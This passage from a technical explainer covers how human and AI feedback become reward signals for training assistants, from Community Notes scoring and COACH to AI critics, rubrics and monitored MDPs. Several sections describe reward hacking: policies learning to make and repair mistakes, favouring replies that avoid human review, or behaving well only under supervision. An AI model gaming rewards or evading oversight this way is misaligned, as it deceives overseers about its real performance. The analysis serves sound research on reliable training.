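A made-up example shows why $i_n$ is better than an average. "Helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, $\mu + i_u$ is 0.4 for every user, and the users are in two camps, one with $f_u = 1$ and the other with $f_u = -1$. A partisan note with $i_n = 0.1$ and $f_n = 0.5$ gets 1 from its own camp and 0 from the other. If 90% of its raters come from its own camp, its average is 0.9. A neutral note with $i_n = 0.4$ and $f_n = 0$ averages 0.8 in both camps. The partisan note therefore has the higher average even though its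 $i_n$ is lower.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this score to train AI note writers. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a new note, and a program would calculate $i_n$ from the predicted ratings as the policy's reward. The paper warns that a policy might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, or settle on a bland style that offends nobody. It also suggests an extra reward for novelty.

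X admitted AI writers to Community Notes in September 2025. The Community Notes team built the largest, the Community Writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes it. It drafts notes with two language models, the general-purpose Grok 4.20 and CN Grok, a Grok model further trained on Community Notes data. In four weeks of June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached "helpful" status, while using 22% of the ratings.

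The system as a whole clearly works, but it is unknown how much of its success comes from training on ratings. Other components choose promising posts, reject weak drafts and delete notes with poor early ratings, sometimes after only three. Deleting these notes saves ratings regardless of how well the system writes. Miller and colleagues compared the complete system with other writers but did not compare CN Grok with Grok 4.20, and they did not control for differences in cost or in the feeds of posts that AI writers drew on. They describe CN Grok's training only in general terms, so it is also unclear whether its reward resembled $i_n$. An outside evaluation, R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, also found that AI notes use ratings efficiently, with 304 ratings per successful correction compared with 908 for human notes.

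X also collects written feedback. In its Collaborative Notes, an AI drafts a note, and contributors can rate it and suggest revisions. The scoring needs at least five ratings, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). The help forum could not use this scoring method with one moderator, because no one could tell from her ratings alone whether a reply appeals to people in general or just to her.

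### Reward, value or advantage?

Suppose the moderator gives a reply +1. If this is a reward in the strict sense, it covers only that reply, and the algorithm should add any later rewards. The +1 might instead be a value, which already includes how well she expects the rest of the conversation to go. Or it might be an advantage, meaning that the reply was better than the assistant's usual reply.

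TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, treats feedback as a value. The name is short for "training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement". As Zhang and colleagues explain, it assumes that the trainer has an ideal policy $\pi_H$ in mind and that her feedback is roughly the value of the action if the learner then follows that policy:

$$H(s,a) \approx Q^{\pi_H}(s,a)$$

TAMER fits a function to all the feedback so far and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It does not add up future feedback, because each number is supposed to account for the action's later consequences already. It also assumes that the trainer's opinion of an action does not depend on how the learner has behaved.

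MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested that last assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares, but the dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds it was bad (it crossed the squares), alright (it took a detour) or good (it took the shortest permitted route), depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the detour. People gave feedback after each step on a scale from −50 to 50, and the researchers compared the groups' feedback on the first step of the third round.

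| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the detour | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People whose dog had been bad praised the same step that the others criticised. This is strong evidence that feedback depends on the learner's current policy, but the feedback matches the advantage less exactly. A dog that had always taken the detour was behaving as usual, so the step's advantage was zero, yet the people who saw this dog gave the lowest mean score. People were apparently also comparing the dog with the behaviour they wanted.

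COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this finding, is short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". It puts the trainer's feedback $f_t$ in the place of the advantage in the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[f_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

When people teach, they praise an improvement and stop praising it once it has become routine. An action's advantage likewise falls to zero once the policy always takes that action, because the action's value then equals the policy's average value. COACH leaves the policy unchanged when there is no feedback.

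COACH also allows for reaction time. People respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, so the program assigns their feedback to an earlier action. For a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, the researchers set the delay at six actions, or about 0.2 seconds. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) needed a delay of just over a second for the video game Minecraft. This correction is unnecessary when a moderator clicks on a particular reply in a transcript.

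Misinterpreting feedback can undo what a learner already knows. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still near a ball, using many quick rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it a single reward for staying, and it drove forward, because TAMER treated the small reward as a new, lower estimate of the value of staying. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely. COACH learned each of the study's five behaviours in under two minutes, while TAMER failed on the two that combined simpler skills. However, the only trainer was one of the researchers.

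Adding up praise as if it were ordinary reward causes a different failure. Suppose the forum's moderator stops commenting on correct first answers, but gives −0.5 for a mistake and 1 for repairing it. A mistake followed by a repair then earns 0.5 in total, more than the 0 for a correct first answer, so the policy would learn to make mistakes and fix them. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier studies that found such "positive reward cycles" when algorithms treated human feedback as reward.

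Treating a value as an advantage is a less serious mistake. If the moderator's scores estimate the return that the current policy will get after each reply, using them in COACH's formula makes the updates noisier but leaves their expected direction unchanged. If she scores only the current reply, however, training ignores its effect on the rest of the conversation, and the policy may again make a quick guess instead of asking a useful question.

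Asking the moderator to choose between two replies at the same point in a conversation removes part of the ambiguity. The average that an advantage subtracts is the same for both replies, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. It still matters whether the moderator is thinking about the rest of the conversation, which the company can influence through its instructions. The company can also mix unlabelled replies from different versions of the assistant, which should make it harder for her to grade each one against the assistant's recent habits.

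### How far judges agree, and what they miss

All these conversions assume that another competent judge would have given a similar verdict. Glaese and colleagues checked this by having two raters independently judge each of about 1,000 dialogues. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.53 for whether the chatbot had broken any of the specific rules, and 0.37 for whether it had broken one general rule against harmful statements. Specific rules therefore gave more consistent verdicts, but agreement was still far from perfect. Some disagreement comes from carelessness and some from conflicts of values between moderators, and a reward model trained only on the flags cannot distinguish the two.

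Judges can also agree because they have all missed the same thing. Xing models this by adding attention to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \eta + \beta\,(R_A - R_B)$$

$R_A$ and $R_B$ are the scores that the evaluator would give after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much of the difference she notices, and $\eta$ is a bias towards one reply, for instance because it comes first. With no bias, she has a 55% chance of choosing A if it scores 0.2 higher and she fully notices the difference. The chance is the same if A scores 2 higher but $\beta$ is 0.1. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as near-ties, although in the second, B might contain a command that wipes the user's backups. Collecting more votes can help, but when $\beta$ falls to a tenth of its value, the minimum number of comparisons needed to establish which reply is better rises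 roughly a hundredfold.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most evaluators are right about every pair. In an example from Xing, A is better than B and B is better than C. Suppose 60% of evaluators prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C because that difference is easy to see. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A, because B's 88% win rate over C raises its score more than A's two 60% win rates raise A's.

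The problem is milder in real data. Xing examined 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. No single set of scores could account for all the results, and chance was an unlikely explanation ($p = 0.008$). But the misfit was small, and it weakened when ties counted as half a win. It could also have arisen because different people voted on different prompts.

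Response times may help to distinguish a true tie from a difference the moderator missed. Xing analysed a dataset in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold between people. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so their speed indicated the size of the difference, which a single choice did not. Conversations vary much more than tilted bars, and a slow verdict may only mean a long transcript. Still, a review tool could record the time without extra work for the moderator, and the company could check whether it predicts which verdicts she would change on a second reading.

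## How does an AI critic's judgement become a reward?

An AI critic can give the same kinds of verdict as a moderator, such as a choice between two replies or a written comment. It can also give the exact probability it assigned to each possible answer, which no moderator can. Developers have turned all of these into rewards, using methods that differ in cost and in how much of the critic's judgement they preserve.

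### Choices that train a reward model

The oldest method keeps the RLHF pipeline but uses an AI critic instead of people to compare replies. A program shows the critic a prompt and two replies, the critic picks one, and a Bradley-Terry reward model is trained on the picks. *Constitutional AI* (2022) made the idea widely known. It used written principles instead of human labels for harm, with the aim of making an assistant harmless without being evasive. After the assistant had been trained on its own revised replies, a model chose which of two replies better followed a principle, and a reward model trained on those choices supplied the reward. The method was attractive partly because it was fast. If the help forum adopts a new rule, its moderator has to judge old conversations again, while a critic needs only a new sentence in its instructions.

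In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared training on AI choices with training on human choices and found that both worked about equally well for summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. AI feedback beat ordinary supervised training even when the critic was the same model as the starting policy, perhaps because recognising a better reply is easier than writing one.

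In the terms of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), the method replaces the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B with the probability that the critic does. More data from the critic cannot correct a difference between these probabilities. If 60% of people prefer A but the critic picks B 70% of the time, B's fitted score is 0.85 higher than A's, and another million choices by the critic only make that figure more precise.

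The critic can also rank two replies correctly but get the size of the difference wrong. If 73% of people choose reply A, its Bradley-Terry score is about 1 higher than the other reply's. If the critic picks A 99 times out of 100, the difference is 4.6, because its repeated choices measure its own consistency rather than how widely people agree.

### Scores and the probability of a "yes"

Lee and colleagues also tried direct-RLAIF, which leaves out the reward model and uses an off-the-shelf language model to score each reply during reinforcement learning. This worked better than training a reward model on AI choices. The critic judges the policy's newest replies directly, whereas a reward model scores them using what it learned from older ones. But scoring every reply with the critic takes more compute, because the critic is usually a much larger model.

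The simplest request is for a whole number from 0 to 10. Such scores are coarse, and ties are a problem for methods like GRPO, which learn nothing from a group of replies with equal rewards. The critic's probabilities help here. Before it writes its score, the critic has a probability $P(k)$ for each possible number $k$, and a program can use the average

$$s = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k\, P(k)$$

Suppose the critic gives a score of 7 a probability of 0.6 and a score of 8 a probability of 0.4 for one reply, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the same scores for another. It would most likely write 7 both times, but the probability-weighted averages are 7.4 and 7.1.

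With only two possible answers, the method becomes simpler still. The program asks "Does this reply solve the user's problem?" and compares the probabilities of the next token being "yes" or "no":

$$s = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If "yes" has probability 0.54, "no" has 0.06 and other tokens share the rest, the score is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.9. This score reflects the critic's judgement and does not mean that 90% of such replies solve the problem. Only a comparison with real outcomes or the moderator's verdicts can show how reliable the score is.

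### Rubrics

A single question leaves the critic to decide what matters, while a rubric tells it what to check and how much each item counts. If item $i$ has weight $w_i$ and the critic's answer is $c_i$, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Take the reply that explained how to reset the settings file in version 5 of the forum's software. The company might use these items:

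| Item | Weight | Critic's answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fix suits the user's version | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A beginner could follow the steps | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| The reply warns that a reset erases saved preferences | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The reward is 0.8. Using "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 instead of yes-or-no answers would give 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.71.

The weights on different criteria reflect their priority, but they can also focus training on the criteria that are harder to meet. Bezalel, Orgad and Globerson (2025), in *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape*, give the example of completing a sentence in exactly four words, the last of which must be "first". They put 80% of the weight on the length and 20% on the last word, because the length was harder to get right.

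As with Sparrow's summed scores, one item can offset another. A reply that is clear and gives a proper warning earns 0.5 even if its fix is useless and for the wrong version. Multiplying the total by the answer to the first item would reduce this score to 0, but the reward would then depend heavily on one answer from the critic.

### Critics that write before they score

A critic can write a criticism before giving its verdict, which lets it check the steps of a response one at a time and base the verdict on what it finds. Researchers call such a critic a generative reward model. A critic that answers with a single token has to finish its whole evaluation before it writes anything.

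Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, trained one called Critic-RM, starting from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. They had human choices between replies but no human criticisms, so the model supplied its own:

1. For each reply, the model wrote ten criticisms, each with a score from 1 to 10.
2. The researchers kept a pair of replies only if the one that people had chosen also had the higher average score.
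3. The model then improved the remaining criticisms, either by summarising them or by ranking them and keeping the best two.
4. Training began with writing criticisms and gradually shifted to predicting a reward from the reply and its criticism together.

The final reward is a continuous number that the model computes after writing its criticism. On RewardBench, a set of comparisons in which the better answer is known, a standard reward model trained on the same choices scored 86.4%. Critic-RM scored 89.6% with summaries and 90.5% with ranking. Averaging the rewards from 32 criticisms of the same reply raised these scores to 90.5% and 91.0%.

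Most of the gain came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to over 94%. On ordinary chat, it fell slightly from 98.3%. Nemotron, a much larger reward model with 340 billion parameters, reached 92.0% without writing criticisms. Writing criticisms first is therefore not the only way to get an accurate critic, but it let Critic-RM beat the standard model with only a tenth of the labelled choices. It is also slower, because the model has to write a criticism of every reply.

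### Right verdicts with wrong criticisms

Critic-RM's filter checks whether the scores agree with people's choices, but not whether the criticisms are true. This weakness is general, because developers usually train such critics by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for picking the reply that people preferred. A wrong argument in mathematics rarely ends in the right answer, but a critic comparing two replies is right half the time by guessing, so it can earn the reward even when its criticisms are false.

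Suppose reply A on the forum tells the user to rename the settings folder, and reply B gives the dangerous advice to delete it. The critic prefers A "because it is more polite". The verdict is right, so training makes the critic more likely to give that reason again. When a dangerous reply is the more polite one, the critic will choose it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, address this with a small number of criticisms written by people. Of their 60,000 training comparisons, 12,000 came with such a criticism and the rest only with a preference. They trained a second model, the MetaCritic, to list the key points that a good criticism of a given pair should cover, and to mark each point in the critic's text as correctly covered, missing or incorrect. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of points with each mark, the quality of the criticism is

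$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

An error counts twice as much as an omission. A criticism that covers three points, misses one and gets one wrong has a quality $q$ of 6/9, or 0.67. The critic's reward for a right verdict is $1 + \lambda q$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the criticism. The reward for a wrong verdict is 0, so that the critic isn't rewarded for good analysis that ends in the wrong choice.

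The key points also help when all of the critic's attempts at a comparison are wrong. The critic learns nothing from these attempts because their rewards are equal. The program then shows the critic which points it missed in one attempt, without revealing the right answer, and lets it try again. If the new verdict is right, the new attempt replaces the failed one. After training, the critic works without the MetaCritic.

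Across seven benchmarks, a critic built on the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 averaged 67.4% accuracy when training rewarded only its verdicts and format, and 70.3% with EnGRICH. Removing only $q$ from the reward lowered average accuracy by only about two points, but raised the share of correct verdicts with unreliable criticisms from 17% to 26%. The 17% and 26% figures are subject to the errors of a language model, GPT-5.5, which compared the critic's criticisms with human ones.

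After its initial training on human criticisms, the part of the MetaCritic that lists key points had to keep learning from the comparisons without criticisms. If it stopped learning at that point, average accuracy dropped to 66.7%, slightly below training on verdicts alone.

Training with the better critic also produced a better policy. Li, Wang and colleagues used each critic as the reward for 100 steps of GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the model scored 84.8% before this training, 83.7% after training with the critic trained on verdicts alone, and 87.1% after training with EnGRICH. These are small differences from short runs, but the model trained with EnGRICH did better on all three tests they used.

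### What one number leaves out

Even a sound criticism usually reaches the policy as a number. In the rubric above, a reply with the wrong fix scores 0.5, and so does a reply with the right fix but confusing steps and no warning. The policy gradient uses the same reward for both, although the first reply needs a different fix and the second needs clearer steps and a warning.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) ranks training methods by how much of a criticism they keep. Some methods show the policy the full text during training. Others use criticisms to select good replies for imitation, or reduce them to a score for each step. Methods that reduce a criticism to a choice between two replies keep the least.

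Two 2026 methods described earlier make use of the criticism's text. One trains the policy to imitate its corrected attempt, and the other trains it to predict the criticism. Song and colleagues compared them with GRPO using only a score, with an 8-billion-parameter policy and a much larger model as critic. The table shows results for first attempts, which the policy made without any criticism. The logic puzzles and mathematics have checkable answers, while an AI judge scored the stories from 1 to 10.

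| Task | GRPO, score only | Imitating corrected attempts | Predicting criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves puzzles | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| MATH500, trained on the DAPO problems | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| LitBench stories | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains were large on the puzzles, where test problems resembled the training problems, and small in mathematics. To test whether the wording mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each criticism with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. The imitation method then did clearly worse, so its advantage did not come only from having a second try.

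Conversations are a harder test because their quality has several aspects and there is no answer key. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model called DITTO to imitate people, including chatbot users, students who make mistakes and characters in novels. A critic scores each attempt, comments on qualities such as believability and adherence to social norms, and writes advice. DITTO tries again with that advice, and GRPO compares the first and second attempts in one group.

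Suppose two first attempts earn rewards of 0.4 and 0.5, and the second attempts earn 0.7 and 0.8. The average is 0.6, so before rescaling, the first attempts have advantages of −0.2 and −0.1, and the second attempts have advantages of 0.1 and 0.2. Training applies these advantages to the probabilities the policy gives each attempt when the advice is removed from the prompt, so the better text becomes more likely even when no critic is present.

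DITTO averaged 0.726 over ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for GRPO with scores alone and 0.533 before training. It scored higher than GRPO on eight tasks, while GRPO led by 0.03 on literary role play and 0.02 on imitating pupils' errors in mathematics. In a social game where characters had secrets to keep, training on scores alone made the policy worse at keeping them, and DITTO preserved this skill better. A total score can rise while one of its parts falls, and the critic's comments give the policy separate information about that part.

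Another approach uses the criticism to correct individual words. Put the criticism $C$ into the prompt, and the same model assigns different probabilities to the next token. Training can then move the policy without the criticism towards the policy with it, by minimising

$$\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, C, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, and the program holds the second set of probabilities fixed during the update. Suppose the policy has written "Now" and gives "delete" a probability of 0.6 as the next word. After reading a note that deleting the folder destroys user data, it gives "delete" 0.1 and "rename" 0.7. Training shifts the probabilities at that word and hardly touches the others. A score for the whole reply would have pushed every word down together. (Critics that score parts of a reply are a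 different answer to the same problem.)

This works only if the model can make use of the criticism. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, therefore train the version of the model that reads the criticism to tell successful attempts from failed ones, and then train the version without the criticism to match it. On scientific reasoning and programming, they report better results than training on scores alone. But a plain right-or-wrong reward ultimately worked best on hard mathematics and for models that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

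Like Song and colleagues, Bezalel and colleagues found a gap between how well a policy performs with criticism and without it. They gave their policy a score and a comment after each attempt, in both training and testing. When allowed up to 20 attempts with comments, their Llama 3 policy met all the constraints in 92.8% of the tasks it had trained on, compared with 87.6% for a policy trained on scores alone but tested under the same conditions. On the first attempt, the policy trained on scores alone did as well or better. Their critics were mostly simple programs and classifiers, whose comments were reliable. Tayal and colleagues warn that a policy trained to act on criticism may also follow criticism that is wrong.

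### How accurate are the critics?

All these methods depend on the critic's judgement, which developers can measure before training a policy against it. The usual test counts how often the critic prefers the reply that people, or an answer key, marked as better. The following percentages come from Li, Wang and colleagues. HelpSteer3 covers general requests, RM-Bench tests subtle differences in content and style, and the next two columns cover creative writing and writing quality. The last column averages all seven benchmarks.

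| Critic | HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench | LitBench | WQ-Arena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, prompted only | 71.3 | 65.8 | 67.0 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, trained on verdicts | 75.8 | 72.6 | 66.7 | 61.9 | 67.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, EnGRICH | 77.7 | 74.7 | 69.6 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| UniRRM-14B | 79.1 | 82.7 | 63.1 | 56.8 | 71.2 |

UniRRM has the highest average but comes last on both writing tests, and its 56.8% on WQ-Arena is not far above guessing. An average over benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to how well a critic will do a particular job. All four critics are small by current standards, so larger ones may do better.

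The kind of error a critic makes matters as much as the number. If it picks the worse reply 30% of the time at random, the better reply still wins 70% of the comparisons, so the model still improves, but slowly. Errors that all favour one kind of reply steadily train the model to produce more of that kind.

Length is the best-known example. Automatic judges tend to rate longer answers higher, enough that the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 has a version that corrects for it. The forum could test whether its critic rewards padding by adding a paragraph of empty reassurance to 200 old replies, scoring them again, and checking whether the average rises.

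Critics that compare two replies can also favour one because of its position, like the evaluators in Xing's model that are biased towards the first reply. Showing the critic each pair in both orders reveals this bias, but doubles the number of judgements it has to make. If the verdict changes with the order, the program can record a tie.

A critic's preference for its own style is harder to detect, because the critic and the policy often come from the same family of models and write in similar ways. Tayal and colleagues note that using one model as both writer and judge can amplify its biases, and that critics trained for judging do better than a model reviewing its own work. The forum could have the moderator and the critic rank unlabelled replies from several models, then check whether the critic ranks replies from its own family higher than the moderator does. Training the policy on a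 biased critic's rewards can magnify any of these preferences.

Judging a whole conversation is harder than judging one reply. *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression* (Yoshida, Mizukami and colleagues, 2025) used 1,600 Japanese conversations of 32 turns each, which people had rated from 0 to 10 on twelve qualities such as empathy, consistency and trust. It compared AI scores with the human ones using a rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

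Prompted GPT-3.5 reached between 0.18 and 0.41, while a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the human ratings reached between 0.76 and 0.89. Model size mattered as well as the ratings, because a fine-tuned version with 1.8 billion parameters reached only 0.32 to 0.55. GPT-3.5 is now old, so the study does not show that prompting fails with current models.

The fine-tuned model was a flawed reward despite its high correlations. It gave good scores to dull replies such as "Yes" or "I think it's good", whatever quality it was supposed to measure. Yoshida and colleagues suspect that naturalness had influenced the human ratings in every category. The conversations used to train the policy were also only four turns long, so the reward model scored shorter dialogues than those it was trained on.

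Ratings of that kind take a small operation a long time to collect. At 50 conversations a week, the forum's moderator would need 32 weeks to rate 1,600, and the assistant would have changed many times before she finished.

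## What should be done with the conversations that no human judged?

Each week the forum's moderator leaves 950 of the 1,000 conversations unread. The company could score them as zero, leave them out of training, or estimate the verdicts she would have given. It could also choose more carefully which 50 she reads.

### Sparse rewards and unobserved rewards

When no moderator reads a conversation, its reward is unobserved, and the moderator might have given it 0.9 or 0.1. A sparse reward is different because it is observed, even though it is nearly always zero. For example, a program that learns chess by playing might receive a reward after every move, 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, and every zero is correct.

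Exploration, the usual answer to sparse rewards, can fail when rewards are unobserved. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large coin at the far end. The learner can observe a coin's reward only if it first pushes a button, which reduces its total reward. Many exploration methods start with a high estimate of the reward for every untried action and lower it when the observed reward is smaller. Here the learner takes the nearer coin without pushing the button and does not observe the reward, so it never lowers its estimate and keeps going back to the small coin.

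Making the other rewards more informative doesn't solve this. If each step also brings a visible penalty that grows with the learner's distance from the large coin, the learner still takes the small one, because that ends the penalties soonest.

### Learning when few episodes have a reward

AI safety researchers took up this problem in 2016 as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The learner sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes but is evaluated on all of them. The simplest approach is to train on the episodes with a visible reward and discard the rest, but this is likely to be slow. The aim is to learn from the other episodes too, ideally almost as fast as if every reward were visible.

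A simple way to test whether a method learns from episodes without a reward is to show it the reward on a random 10% of episodes in an easy control task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. If the method needs ten times as many episodes as it does when it sees every reward, it has learned nothing from the other 90%.

Even without a reward, the forum's 950 unread conversations show how users react to a clarifying question, which can improve a value model's forecasts. They also contain easily collected signals, such as a thank-you or a repeated complaint, that may predict the moderator's verdict. Comparing these signals with her 50 verdicts can show when they are reliable. Christiano and colleagues' reward model was an early success for this approach, since people had judged very little of the behaviour it scored.

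### Monitored Markov decision processes

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, gave the problem a general formal definition. They add a second process, the monitor, to the ordinary MDP. The monitor has its own states, such as whether the moderator is on duty, and its own actions, such as asking her for a review. It also has its own reward $r^M$, which can be negative to represent the cost of asking. The reward for the task itself is the environment reward $r^E$, and the learner receives

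$$\hat{r}^E_t = \begin{cases} r^E_t & \text{if the monitor shows the reward} \\ \bot & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The symbol $\bot$ means "unobserved". It is not a number, so a program cannot add it to a return by mistake. The learner's goal is to maximise the expected discounted sum of $r^E_t + r^M_t$, including the environment rewards it does not observe.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a supervisor who leaves. The learner stops receiving rewards, but its task stays the same, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. A policy that behaves well only under supervision therefore has a low true return.

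Some algorithms are guaranteed to eventually find the best policy if every reward is visible at least some of the time, the learner can reach every situation, and the monitor never shows a false reward. No algorithm is guaranteed to do so if even one reward is never visible.

Kazemipour and colleagues therefore look for the policy that does best in the worst case, where every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value. In their example, a learner can go right and find a snake, go up and find gold bars, or go left to an outcome it can never see. It should go up, even if there is a treasure chest on the left.

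Too much pessimism would stop the learner from trying actions whose rewards are visible only occasionally. The algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues therefore uses some episodes to look for rewards it has not yet seen and the rest to maximize return. They prove that, with high probability, the algorithm falls noticeably short of the best worst-case policy on only a limited number of steps. Their bound on that number is proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward, so the bound grows tenfold if that chance falls from 10% to 1%.

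In 48 small test environments, the algorithm beat an earlier method in 43 and roughly matched it in five. It found the best worst-case policy even when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time it was on. It needed 30% fewer steps when given a description of the monitor in advance.

The algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state, which is impractical for dialogue because conversations rarely repeat word for word. Pessimism also does little to teach the model what to say. If the moderator cannot read Portuguese, every reply to a Portuguese-speaking user gets the same lowest reward, so a correct answer scores no higher than a wrong one.

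### Why an unread conversation should not count as zero

If the moderator picks her 50 conversations at random from the 1,000, scoring the others as zero only weakens the reward signal. A reply that deserves a reward of $R$ gets $0.05R$ on average, so better replies still earn more. The expected policy gradient keeps its direction but is a twentieth as large. A KL penalty with an unchanged $\beta$ then counts twenty times as much relative to the reward, so the policy may hardly move from the starting model.

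The damage is worse when the chance of a review depends on the reply. Take two bad replies:

- Reply A makes users lose data and deserves −1. Few notice at the time, so the moderator reviews only 2% of these conversations. The average recorded reward is 0.02 × (−1) = −0.02.
- Reply B is curt and deserves −0.2. Users complain immediately, so she reviews half of these conversations. The average recorded reward is 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.10.

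Training would favour reply A, although it is five times as bad. Scoring unread conversations as zero rewards the policy for avoiding review when verdicts are mostly negative, and for attracting review when they are mostly positive.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, observed the second effect in a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot received a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and -1 for watering a wet one. At each step it could choose to see its reward, for a penalty of 0.2. The best policy is to learn the task and then stop checking the reward, because a plant benefits from water whether or not the robot sees the reward.

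When the program counted hidden rewards as zero, the robot never stopped paying, because a correct watering seemed to be worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it paid and nothing if it didn't. When the program discarded steps with hidden rewards, the robot still paid every time it watered. The robot learned to stop paying only when the program estimated the hidden rewards with a reward model, and it also earned the most that way.

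Discarding unread conversations also skews the feedback if the moderator reads only those that end in a complaint. A reply that helps 99 users and fails one then looks like a failure, because she sees only the conversation where it failed.

### Weighting verdicts by the chance of review

The company can correct this distortion if it knows the probability $p$ that the moderator would review each conversation. It divides each verdict by $p$ and keeps the zeros for unread conversations:

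$$\tilde{R} = \begin{cases} R/p & \text{if she reviewed the conversation} \\ 0 & \text{if she did not} \end{cases}$$

The average is $p \times R/p = R$, the correct value. Reply A now gets −50 in 2% of cases, for an average of −1. Reply B gets −0.4 in half of cases, for an average of −0.2, so B correctly scores higher.

The drawback is that $\tilde{R}$ has high variance when $p$ is small. Its variance is $R^2(1-p)/p$, which is 49 for reply A and 0.04 for reply B. To estimate the average reward with a standard error of 0.1, the company would need 4,900 conversations containing reply A but only four containing reply B. Capping the largest weights reduces the variance but brings back some of the distortion.

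The method also requires that every conversation has some chance of review, because weighting cannot make up for a kind of conversation that the moderator never reads. The company can ensure this by choosing conversations at random. For example, if the AI critic flags 60 of 1,000 conversations as suspicious, the moderator might read a random 30 of those and a random 20 of the other 940. Each flagged conversation she reads then gets a weight of 2, and each unflagged one gets a weight of 47.

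If her verdicts average 0.40 on the flagged conversations and 0.72 on the rest, the plain average of all 50 verdicts is 0.53. The weighted average is 0.70, which is a much better estimate of the assistant's performance over the week.

### Predicting the missing verdicts

Weighting does not use the content of the unread conversations. A reward model does, but its predictions may be wrong for conversations unlike those the moderator reviewed.

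Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this by making the robot's rewards visible only in the left half of a room. Their reward model learned from that half alone, yet the robot watered the plants on the right almost as well. The reward model succeeded because the plants on the two sides were alike, but no algorithm can guarantee success, because the hidden rewards could have been anything.

The researchers then put cacti, which should not be watered, in the right half only. The robot watered them about as often as the ordinary plants, although the program represented cacti differently.

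As a remedy, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models tend to agree about familiar cases and disagree about unfamiliar ones. To train the most cautious policy, they repeatedly drew ten of the models and improved the policy's performance according to whichever gave it the lowest reward. The robot had now seen the results of watering ordinary plants and cacti, but not several new kinds of plant. With a single reward model, it watered one new kind about four times per episode, though that figure is very uncertain (95% interval 0.8 to 8). With the cautious policy, it watered that kind about a fifth as often and ordinary plants slightly more.

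### Correcting the AI critic with human verdicts

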